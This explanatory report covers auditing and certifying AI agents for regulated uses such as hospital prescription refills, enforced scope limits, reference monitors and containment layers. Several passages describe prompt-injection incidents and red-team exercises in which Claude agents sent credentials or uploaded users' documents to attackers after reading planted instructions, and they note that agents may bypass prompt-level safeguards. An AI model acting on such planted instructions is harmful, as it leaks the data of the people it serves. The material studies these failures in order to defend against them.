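# Auditing and Certifying AI Systems for Regulated Uses

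## Audits, certificates and the limits set on an AI system

Auditing and certification let people rely on products they cannot examine themselves. Hospitals, banks, airlines and public bodies cannot use many products, from pacemakers to payment software, until someone has checked and approved them. These institutions are now starting to use AI systems, some of which move appointments, send email and change records as well as produce text. One proposed way to approve such a system is to audit the limits set on it. An organisation writes down what the system may do, ordinary software enforces those limits, and an auditor examines the limits and their enforcement instead of trying to establish that the AI model itself is trustworthy.

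### Who checks a lift

The standard vocabulary for this kind of checking is in *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). For example, a technical document might require a hospital's passenger lift to stop within a certain distance when it runs too fast and to keep its doors shut between floors. Each of these is a *specified requirement*, meaning a stated need or expectation. *Conformity assessment* is the demonstration that an object, such as the lift, fulfils specified requirements. The term is broad, and the object can also be a service, an organisation, a person or even a claim. The demonstration can also show that the object does not meet the requirements.

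Several activities supply the evidence. An engineer *tests* the lift by loading the car and measuring the stopping distance according to a set procedure. An inspector examines the installed lift and decides whether it conforms, using professional judgement where a requirement is general. In an *audit*, the auditor gathers relevant information about the object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object meets the requirements. For the lift, that might mean comparing the maintenance records with the schedule in the technical document. According to a note to ISO/IEC's definition, somebody has to define the requirements before the audit so that the auditor can obtain the right information, which matters a good deal for AI.

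*Evaluation* is a looser term, which people who work on AI mostly use for running a system on a set of tasks and scoring the results. An evaluation of this kind needs no pass mark. Measuring how smoothly the lift rides gives a buyer some information, but it can't establish conformity until somebody sets the smoothness required. British policy uses a broader term, *assurance*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems, and lists developers, deployers and outside firms among those who can provide it.

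Even when the evidence is good, someone must review it, decide whether it shows that the lift meets the requirements, and issue a statement to that effect. Issuing the statement is called *attestation*. An attestation by the manufacturer is a *declaration*, while one by a third party, independent of the manufacturer and with no interest in using the lift, is a *certification*. The hospital could also send its own engineers to assess the lift before paying for it. That would be a second-party assessment, and ISO/IEC has no special word for a statement that results from one. Regulators also count as second parties when they act to protect users of the product.

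These labels depend on who controls the work. If a manufacturer hires an outside consultant and directs the audit, it is still a first-party audit. Likewise, if a developer controls a consultancy's examination of an AI system, the result is not third-party evidence, even if the two companies are formally separate.

People need a reason to trust the certification body. In *accreditation*, an accreditation body examines the certification body and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment, but the accreditation body issues no statement about the lift.

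A certificate covers only the objects and characteristics named in its scope, so a certificate for one lift model at one maximum load does not cover a heavier load. The certifier keeps the certificate valid through surveillance, the systematic repetition of assessment activities, and may suspend or withdraw it when the lift no longer meets the requirements. A certificate provides assurance but is not a legal guarantee. It is also not permission to sell or use a product, although a government can make it a condition of permission. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing.

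### Certifying the maker and certifying the product

The lift company's brochure might show a certificate to ISO 9001, an international standard that sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system but none for its products. A hospital manager could easily mistake it for a certificate for the lift. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* explains what the certificate covers. (IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, was an association of national accreditation bodies. It merged into a successor organisation in 2026, according to *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*, a page from the American accreditation body ANAB.) A certified company should specify the characteristics of its products, monitor them, correct faults found after delivery and look for their causes. The certificate does not imply that any product conforms to a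 standard, or that every unit will be free of faults.

Similarly, a food factory can hold a certificate to ISO 22000, the standard for food safety management, and still have to recall a batch. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000* warns that a certificate does not mean that recalls will never happen, that the products themselves are certified, or that the certifier has verified full compliance with the law.

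ISO/IEC 17021 governs bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services. UKAS, the British accreditation body, lists the two standards separately in *Certification Body Accreditation*, so a buyer checking a certifier's competence has to ask which kind of certificate is involved.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard for AI and covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A bank can learn something about a supplier's procedures from this certificate, but not whether the loan assistant it bought can move money between accounts. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) warns that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. This Certification Working Group report was written by academics, auditors and company staff from a collaboration that the University of Toronto's Schwartz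 Reisman Institute helped to set up. The group thought new legislation might require certification of specific AI systems, but it preferred joint certificates, because a product with large unknowns needs checks on both the product and how its maker handles risk.

Those unknowns make product certification harder for AI than for lifts. A certifier who has tested a brake can reasonably expect it to behave much the same next month. The Certification Working Group points out that AI systems change gradually from version to version, that their results can be probabilistic, and that developers often build on opaque models that someone else trained for other settings. Enforced limits are attractive because they give the certifier something else to examine that behaves more like the brake.

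### What an agent is, and where software can stop it

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, reports no consensus on a definition but finds that agents generally plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents are built around a language model. Developers give it written instructions, often a memory, and software tools for jobs such as querying a database or making a payment.

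The model itself executes none of this. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the usual sequence:

1. The developer describes the available tools and the form that their inputs must take.
2. When a task calls for a tool, the model emits a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments.
3. The developer's application reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model.
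4. The exchange repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

Suppose a hospital runs an AI booking agent. To postpone a patient's scan, the model outputs a request such as "move appointment", with a patient number and a new date. The calendar does not change until another program carries out the request, and that program can first check it against a set of rules and refuse.

Harmful text is harder to block than a harmful structured request. If a chatbot advises a patient to give up a medicine, the harm comes from the patient reading that advice, and a program meant to block it would have to judge what the words mean. A request to move a scan has a name and a couple of arguments, so a few lines of conventional code can check whether the patient is on the clinic's list and whether the date falls inside the permitted range.

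The hospital cannot always stop a tool call before it runs, though. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's application usually sees those calls only once they have finished. The hospital can leave such a tool switched off, but it has less opportunity to refuse a particular search. Tools also vary widely in what they allow an agent to do. IMDA singles out computer-use agents, which operate a computer and browser and can therefore do whatever a person could do with them. It calls the range of actions open to an agent its action-space and distinguishes this from autonomy, the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. For example, an agent with only three narrow tools may still have wide freedom to plan.

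The *scope boundary* is the stated limit on what a system may do, with which data, for whom and under which conditions. The booking agent's boundary might allow it only to move radiology clinic appointments to dates within the next ninety days, for patients already on the clinic's list.

*Containment* means keeping the system's effects on the world inside its scope boundary without relying on the system's cooperation. A prompt instruction telling the model to stay within radiology is not containment, because it works only if the model follows it. In its advice on one open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" prompt-level safeguards. A containment layer meets the definition because it is ordinary software between the model and the world that permits or refuses each action, whatever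 the model was trying to do.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across organisational boundaries, finds that narrowing an agent's scope makes it more controllable and less able to cause harm, but also far less general-purpose. A narrow scope suits fairly simple tasks that need more flexibility than a traditional program offers, such as claims processing or a customer service portal. The analysis also notes that regulated industries may require strict control over an agent's behaviour while it runs, so hospitals and banks may have to accept less general-purpose agents.

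### The claim and its main difficulty

The first reason to certify an AI system by its limits is that an auditor needs a requirement to check it against. Zhao and colleagues argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that nobody can check a statement such as "our agent is safe", because it names no policy, no period and no records that would settle it. A scope boundary supplies much of what is missing. Records could contradict the statement "In March the booking agent moved appointments only within radiology", but the right records must exist, and a written boundary does not create them. Nian, Yuan and colleagues accordingly treat auditability in *Auditable Agents* (2026) as a property the system must have, separate from the auditing that someone later performs.

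Enforcing limits outside the model changes what an auditor needs evidence about. Most methods for making AI safe work on the model, through training or through monitoring its reasoning, so their assurance depends on assumptions about learned behaviour that nobody can fully verify. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) draws an alternative from older engineering. A reactor's control rods drop under gravity when active control fails, and a relief valve opens at its threshold pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise. Neither device relies on the rest of the plant working properly. If a containment layer works in the same way, an auditor can examine conventional code without assessing the model's intentions, and a new version of the model need not invalidate the evidence about the limits.

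This argument still requires trust, but in different things. The layer has to work as specified, every outside effect has to pass through it, and the written rules have to capture what the hospital wanted to prevent. Auditors of other products already know how to ask these kinds of questions about software, configuration and drafting. Such questions are probably easier than questions about what a model will do in a situation that nobody has tried.

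Even if containment worked perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much of it is enough. Suppose a hospital has two booking agents, one allowed to cancel a single appointment a day and the other fifty. An auditor could establish that each stays within its limit but would have no basis for telling the hospital whether fifty is acceptable, or how small the chance of a failure in the containment layer should be. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for the statistical certification of AI systems, observes that no major regulatory framework defines "acceptable risk" quantitatively. It proposes that a competent authority set a tolerable failure probability before any developer tries to show compliance. The Certification Working Group likewise thinks that standards bodies are the wrong place to settle such aims and that governments have the legitimacy to do it.

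ISO/IEC uses the term *scheme* for the rules that identify the requirements and the method of assessment. Each scheme has an owner who is responsible for it, and the owner can be a government authority, a trade association or the certification body itself. A certifier could therefore issue a genuine certificate of containment based on a threshold it chose itself.

The main doubt about this approach is that a system can do harm while staying inside its limits. The booking agent might postpone an urgent scan by two months even though the patient is on its list, the new date is permitted and every record is in order. IMDA classes actions outside an agent's permitted scope as unauthorised and lists erroneous and biased actions separately. Moon and Varshney say that their method's guarantees cannot cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation. How much this matters depends on the use. A cap on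 payments limits the loss from a bad payment fairly well, but an agent that advises doctors could do nearly all its damage without attempting a forbidden action.

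## Writing down what a system may do

Somebody has to write down a limit before anyone can audit it. David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that people who skip this step can't meaningfully call a system safe. Engineers check a product by comparing it with its requirements, so it must be possible for the product to fail those requirements. His example is a metal rod, which the maker might rate for a certain load, for a certain time, within a range of temperatures. Engineers can test all of this, and the same rod can pass for one use and fail for another.

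Manheim thought that machine learning models had nothing like this rating. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, check for many known kinds of failure, but they have no prior statement of what the model must do, what it must not do and where it should not be used. He concluded that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without clearly stating its safe uses, checking it against a relevant standard and telling people not to use it for anything else.

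Several readers objected. One pointed out that a rod in a car is equally safe whether or not a standard for it exists, although using an unrated rod would be foolish. Another observed that people can talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, even though there is no standard for bears. Some outcomes also need no specification, since almost everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed 99% of life on Earth.

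These replies seem right about safety itself. The wrong drug harms a patient whether or not the hospital has banned it. But the replies weaken the argument less when it is applied to audits, because an auditor reports what people have grounds to believe about a system. Manheim accepted that a thing can be safe without anyone knowing it. He offered a narrower title, which was roughly that if nobody can specify the ways a system might be unsafe, nobody can claim it is safe in those ways.

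Obvious cases don't help an auditor much either. Everybody would agree that an agent has failed if it orders ten times the prescribed dose, but they might disagree about one that renews a blood-pressure drug for ninety days when the patient last saw a doctor fourteen months ago. A hospital will probably see many more requests of the second kind, so somebody has to decide in advance how many months can pass between the last visit and a renewal.

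A more troublesome objection for certification is that the standard must itself be reasonable. Passing a bad standard proves little, and any definition of "reasonable" eventually rests on informal judgement unless people can formalise everything. Another commenter added that standards have not stopped other industries from drifting into failure. Manheim replied that he had never called a standard sufficient. A written boundary therefore makes it possible to check a system but does not make the system safe, so someone has to examine the boundary itself as well as whether the system complies with it.

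### How regulated fields write their limits

US medical device rules start from *intended use*, which federal regulations define as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intent from what those people say about the product, its design and how they distribute it. The *indications for use* name the condition and the patients the device is meant for. For example, in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Its indication covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, and it names a single camera model. A clinic that runs the software on a child's photographs, or on photographs from another camera model, is using it outside the indication even if the software still produces a result.

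Intended use also helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that an agent that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients does not automatically fall under device regulation. The hospital is responsible for governing the agent and sets the conditions under which it may operate. For a lot of hospital software, then, the buyer may have to write down what the system is allowed to do.

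The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act lists systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. Two banks could therefore run similar models on similar data and face different obligations because the purposes differ.

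The Act also defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The provider of a high-risk system must consider the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. A company that sells a credit-scoring system, for example, might have to consider the risks of a client using the scores to screen job applicants.

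The engineering body SAE International defines a driving automation system's *operational design domain* as the conditions under which it is designed to function. These may include geography, weather, time of day and road features. California's 2023 permit for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system covered certain highways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour and excluded heavy rain, heavy fog and construction zones. The EU's aviation safety agency has adapted the SAE definition for machine-learning components in aircraft.

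An operational design domain is closer to what an agent needs than an intended use, because a car can check its speed and position while moving, whereas the IDx-DR indication depends largely on clinic staff following it. All these definitions mainly describe where and for what purpose a product should work, but an agent's boundary must also list the actions it may take.

### A hospital agent that drafts refills

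A hypothetical hospital agent drafts prescription refills. When a patient asks for more of a drug they already take, the agent collects the relevant facts and prepares the renewal, and a clinician signs it. The agent has a close counterpart in Utah, where the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions through an AI chatbot in the winter of 2025–26 under a temporary waiver of state rules.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties had already signed in October 2025, sets specific limits on what Doctronic's AI may do. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug and the agreement lists it. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Patients have to prove their identity and photograph the label or pill bottle. Doctronic then queries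 a national prescription database and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription that differs, for example in dose. Doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reach a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, they review a monthly sample of 5 to 10%.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication instead of 250 patients overall. It also reports that patients must verify that they are physically in Utah, while the agreement refers to Utah residents. A Utah resident on holiday in Nevada would meet the agreement's condition but not the one in the article, so an auditor would need to know which text was in force.

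The hospital's boundary for its own refill agent might look like this:

| Part of the boundary | Limits on the refill agent |
|---|---|
| Actions | Read a patient record, message the patient, create a draft refill, pass a case to a clinician. The agent has no tool for signing a prescription, sending one to a pharmacy, or starting, stopping or changing a drug. |
| Arguments | Patient number, drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy. The drug and dose must match the active prescription, the quantity must be 30, 60 or 90 days, and the pharmacy must be the one on file. |
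| Data | The requesting patient's prescriptions, allergies, test results, visit dates and clinical notes. |
| Recipients | Drafts go to the clinician responsible for the patient. Messages go only to that patient, through the hospital's portal. |
| Conditions | The patient is an adult with an open refill request and a visit in the past twelve months. The drug is on the hospital's approved list and is not a controlled substance. |
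| Hand-over to a person | A clinician signs every refill before the prescribing system sends it to the pharmacy. The agent passes on the whole case, without a draft, if a condition fails, if the records conflict, or if the patient reports a new symptom or asks for a person. |

The hospital permanently requires a clinician's signature, whereas Utah planned to replace it with reviews of a sample of refills. Doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic refill in July 2026, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but the company expected to fully automate refills soon.

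Utah's list of about 190 drugs is a good test of the demand that a standard be reasonable. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), several licensed clinical experts reviewed the list before launch, and the state removed the extra drugs they considered too risky. But the head of the state's medical licensing board told AP that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news, and 11 of the board's 14 members later asked the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, on the grounds that a doctor was still approving every refill (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

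In May 2026, after public criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, the policy office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. Until the state acted on that proposal, a flecainide renewal could still satisfy the written boundary. An auditor who checked only compliance would have passed such a renewal even after the board members objected.

After about three months of the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But doctors had authorised every renewal in that period, so the record so far is evidence about the AI and the doctors together, and it can't settle whether the list is reasonable.

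It is also unclear which regulator should approve such limits. Doctronic's executives consider the service part of the practice of medicine, which US states regulate, while some experts told AP that the company may have moved into an area the FDA regulates. The FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

### Rules that software can decide

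The limits in the table differ in how a hospital could enforce them. Moon and Varshney call a property *boundary-enforceable* if software can decide whether it holds from the requested action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the system, without interpreting the model's language. For example, to enforce the rule "only this patient's record", the containment layer compares the patient number in each request for a record with the number on the open case, and refuses the request if they differ. The rules on quantity and pharmacy work the same way. The twelve-month rule also needs a date from the patient's record, but checking it is still simple arithmetic. In some cases engineers can prove that a layer enforces such rules for every request the model could make.

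The hospital will also want limits on meaning, such as "no misleading advice", which a containment layer can't check by comparing numbers and dates. Zhao, writing on auditable claims, puts "discloses no identifying information" in the same group, because even complete records of an agent's actions would not show whether it had complied. The hospital could ask a second AI model to read each message, and Doctronic's proposal includes automated review of this kind. This may well catch mistakes, but enforcing the limit would then depend on the second model's learned behaviour.

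Some hand-over rules are easy for software to apply, such as those that compare two doses, but it is much harder to recognise that "I've been a bit wobbly on the stairs" describes a new symptom. The Utah agreement has the same mixture. It also requires a hand-over when clinical complexity exceeds a safety threshold, which relies on the AI to detect that a case is too difficult for it.

Drafters can sometimes replace a limit that requires judgement with one that software can check. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed this for several riskier drugs on the list. Before each refill of apixaban or rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, the system would ask set questions about bleeding, recent procedures and other medicines, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first fill would last 30 days, a doctor would have to see the patient at around day 90, and current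 laboratory values would have to be on file before release. A program can check for a recent test result and a completed form, but deciding whether the drug still suits the patient requires clinical judgement. The checks only partly replace that judgement, because the result on file may be alarming or the patient may tick "no" without understanding the question.

### A harmful refill inside the limits

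Suppose a 34-year-old woman asks the hospital's agent for another ninety days of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug that is also on Utah's list. She saw her doctor five months ago, the dose matches her prescription and the pharmacy is the one on file. But she is pregnant, and lisinopril can seriously injure or kill a foetus. Her record mentions the pregnancy only once, in the middle of a note from another clinic. The agent misses it and writes in the draft that nothing relevant has changed. The clinician, who has forty drafts to review before lunch, signs it.

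The agent broke no enforceable rule. It opened the correct record, chose a listed drug in a permitted quantity and sent the draft to the right person, who signed it. Moon and Varshney use the term *property-completeness gap* for a written policy that fails to capture what people intended. Better enforcement would not have helped this patient, because the containment layer had already enforced the hospital's policy as written.

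The hospital could add a rule that blocks lisinopril whenever the record contains a pregnancy code. The rule is worth adding, but it would not have helped here because nobody had entered the code. The same problem is worse in Utah, because Doctronic works mainly from a dispensing record and the patient's own answers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a dispensing record may lack information such as laboratory results, new diagnoses and pregnancy. The record may also show a prescription as active after a doctor has stopped the drug.

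The office considered requiring access to the patient's full health record, or a free telehealth appointment for patients without one. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage these and record why patients decline. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills based on the pharmacy's own files. These are fair points, and human prescribers often work with incomplete records too.

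The office also argues, less convincingly, that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposes laboratory checks for apixaban, rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. It also concedes that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose.

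The hospital could shorten the list of drugs the agent may refill until a mistake could hardly hurt anyone, but the agent might then handle little beyond hay fever tablets and vitamin D. If the list were longer, a certificate could cover whose record the agent opened, which drugs and quantities it drafted, and whether a clinician signed, but not whether each refill was a good idea.

### Limits drawn too wide

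A boundary may also permit actions that the job doesn't need. If the developers connect the refill agent to the hospital's general prescribing tool, for example, it might be able to cancel prescriptions. Security specialists call such an agent *over-privileged*. In the worst case, the agent gets a tool that can run any command. Moon and Varshney note that the guarantee is then no better than that tool.

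Software that finds surplus permissions before an agent runs would help auditors. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Each configuration lists the capabilities an agent has for a given task or role, and the method must flag those the agent does not need. One method was a scanner that combines five simple rules citing guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice.

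The researchers scored each method with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged capabilities that really are surplus) and recall *R* (the share of surplus capabilities that the method flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A trivial method that flags everything has perfect recall. Since 43% of all the capabilities were surplus, its precision is 0.43 and its F1 is 0.601. The scanner reached 0.654 with a recall of 0.910, which implies a precision of about 0.51, so roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. The 95% interval for its lead over the trivial method runs from 0.030 to 0.077, so the lead is probably not a fluke of which configurations happened to be in the collection. The results by source are much less uniform:

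| Source | Configurations | Basis for the correct answers | F1, flagging everything | F1, five-rule scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (teams of agents) | 298 | Agreement between two AI models | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n (workflow templates) | 219 | Agreement between two AI models | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP (servers that offer tools to agents) | 144 | Agreement between two AI models | 0.654 | 0.644 |
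| InjecAgent (a benchmark of attacks on agents) | 340 | Whether the tool belonged to the user's task or the attack | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent (a coding agent) | 130 | Tools listed but not used in one run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic | 56 | Surplus permissions added on purpose | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All sources pooled | 1,187 | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The scanner beats the trivial method on four sources and falls slightly below it on the other two. The pooled figure doesn't show this, partly because it counts capabilities instead of configurations, so the large MCP servers, one of which has 622 capabilities, dominate it. The sources also contain very different amounts of over-privilege. The scores for flagging everything imply that only about 8% of the n8n capabilities were surplus, against about 62% of the synthetic ones.

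The high score on InjecAgent is especially misleading. Zhao and colleagues found that the tool the user needed always came first in those configurations, so a rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest scores 1.000 on this source without checking any names or permissions. The SWE-agent answers have a different weakness, because a tool that went unused in one run may still be necessary. The refill agent might go a week without passing a difficult case to a clinician, but it should keep the tool for doing so.

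The better evidence comes from CrewAI and n8n, where the best method's lead over flagging everything held up when the researchers checked how they had built the collection. But the AI models that supplied the answers agreed with each other least on these two sources. An AI model that had played no part in setting the answers did somewhat better as the scanner, scoring 0.695 overall against 0.648 for the five rules on the same configurations, though it did worse than the rules on n8n.

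A scan like this could give a hospital a list of permissions to question, but a clean result would be weak evidence that the refill agent's boundary is narrow enough. Someone who knows how refills work would still have to go through the agent's tools one at a time and ask what the agent couldn't do without each one.

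## Enforcing the limits outside the model

A written boundary constrains the refill agent only if something enforces it. The easiest method is to put each rule in the prompt or rely on refusals the developer has trained into the model. Neither contains the agent, and both give an auditor weak evidence. Testing the agent on a few thousand requests would cover only those requests and that version of the model, and nobody can reliably predict from a model's parameters how it will handle the next request. If a separate program rejects every draft for a drug that isn't on the approved list, the auditor can read the rule and then look for ways around the program.

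Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports how well safeguards inside the model resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts. Those are good results, but a hospital can't control how often an attacker tries. In a separate internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt that looked like routine work, and Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt came from the model's own user, so it did not look unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the attack.

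Asking a person to approve each action is not a dependable substitute for enforced limits. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. A clinician who has to sign forty drafts in a morning may well do the same.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that a panel of specialists had concluded nobody could certify the systems then on sale for this use. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and writes programs to access other people's data. An AI agent is in a similar position, since it has valid access and generates requests its operator didn't write.

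The panel recommended building systems around a *reference monitor*. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. The refill agent's row would have "read" under the requesting patient's record, "create" under draft refills and nothing under signed prescriptions.

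Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- **Always invoked.** If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
- **Tamper-proof.** A user who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything.
- **Small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

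The operating system of one Honeywell computer failed on all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely, and attackers had already broken into it several times.

A rule in a prompt is no better at enforcing a limit. The model can produce a request without applying the rule, text it reads later may override the rule, and the mechanism that would have to apply the rule has billions of parameters.

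Anderson also explained why attacking a system is a poor way to certify it. If hired attackers fail to get in, the client learns only that those attackers failed. Certification required proving that the design was secure and then demonstrating that the finished system matched it. The panel thought existing machines could support this if users could only choose from fixed queries, but not if they could write their own programs. A refill agent with four narrow tools resembles the fixed-query system, while one that can run any command resembles the programmable system.

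The reference monitor depends on the rest of the system to identify each user correctly, on guards and locks to protect the equipment, and on the hardware to work. If a patient's estranged husband logs in with her password, the monitor will handle his requests as if they were hers.

### One refill request, step by step

A containment layer applies the reference monitor's idea to an agent's actions. When a patient asks for ninety more days of lisinopril, the request should pass through six steps:

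1. **The model proposes an action.** It emits a structured request to create a draft refill.
2. **The containment layer parses the request.** It rejects an unknown tool, a missing or extra argument, or a quantity that isn't a number. It also puts the values into a standard form, so that it checks exactly what the prescribing system will receive.
3. **The layer checks the policy.** It fetches the active prescription and the date of the last visit from the hospital's records, without relying on the model's account of them, and compares them with the request.
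4. **The layer looks up a grant.** A *grant* is a permission issued by a separate authorization server for a particular action or set of actions. This one might allow one draft for this patient, today, in response to this refill request.
5. **The action runs or the layer refuses it.** The layer creates the draft if every check passes. If a check fails, or if the authorization server doesn't answer, it refuses and sends the case to a clinician.
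6. **The layer writes a record.** It stores the request, the decision, the version of the policy and the result, including for refused requests.

The policy covers every refill agent of this type, while the grant covers one agent's work for one patient. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym's agent that was allowed to call a particular service but could change anyone's reservation. A hospital could make the same mistake by giving its agent general access to the prescribing system.

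The steps work only if the agent can't reach the prescribing system any other way, a condition known as *effect exclusivity*. The simplest precaution is to give the system's password to the containment layer and keep it out of the agent's environment. The order of the steps matters too. Anthropic reports that earlier versions of Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so an attacker's code in those settings could run before the user answered.

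### The layers underneath

The containment layer is itself a program running on a computer. If the agent can also write and run code, that code might open its own connection to the prescribing system, so engineers add limits lower down:

| Layer | What it can limit | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The files and system functions that the agent's program may use | Whether a permitted draft is right for the patient |
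| Operating system or virtual machine | The users, processes and folders that exist from the program's point of view | What the program does with a folder that staff have shared with it |
| Network | The addresses the program may connect to | What the program does at a permitted address |
| Hardware | Physical connections, and the separation between virtual machines on one processor | The content of any request |

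All of these parts belong to the *trusted base*, meaning everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not check.

Anthropic has described how such layers affected its own products. A sandbox that blocks Claude Code's network connections by default cut permission requests by 84%, making the product easier to use. The company first ran its office agent, Claude Cowork, entirely inside a virtual machine, but any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable, so engineers moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also prevented customers' security software from monitoring what the agent did. Customers can export logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring, so stronger isolation may remove a source of evidence for auditors.

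Claude Cowork also had a failure in which every layer worked as intended. The network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. Instructions hidden in a file led Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The rules restricted which addresses the agent could reach but not whose account it could use there. The repaired software accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Anthropic notes that the widely used isolation software it relied on had been dependable and that the part it built itself failed, which suggests that auditors should start with the custom parts.

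### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

A containment layer can check whether a request follows the rules, but it cannot detect whether the model made the request because of a sentence planted in a clinic note. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to prevent untrusted text from determining an agent's actions.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as the clinic notes, but has no tools and can only return values, such as a date or a drug name. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the plan, makes the tool calls, and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each call, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments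 and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

For refills, the hospital could require that the pharmacy name in a draft come from the hospital's own files. If the quarantined model took the name from a note instead, the label would show that source and the policy would block the draft, even if the name looked plausible.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *control-flow integrity* from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that the plan alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Separating the two models guarantees this, but untrusted text can still influence the values in those calls, so CaMeL also needs labels and policies. Neither the separation nor the labels and policies ensure that the values are correct. If the quarantined model overlooks the pregnancy in the lisinopril patient's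 notes and returns "no relevant change", the plan continues.

Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model when the checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. Such a design also can't settle every case. If a user tells an agent to do whatever a document says, and the document includes an instruction to make a payment, the software can't determine whether the user wanted that payment.

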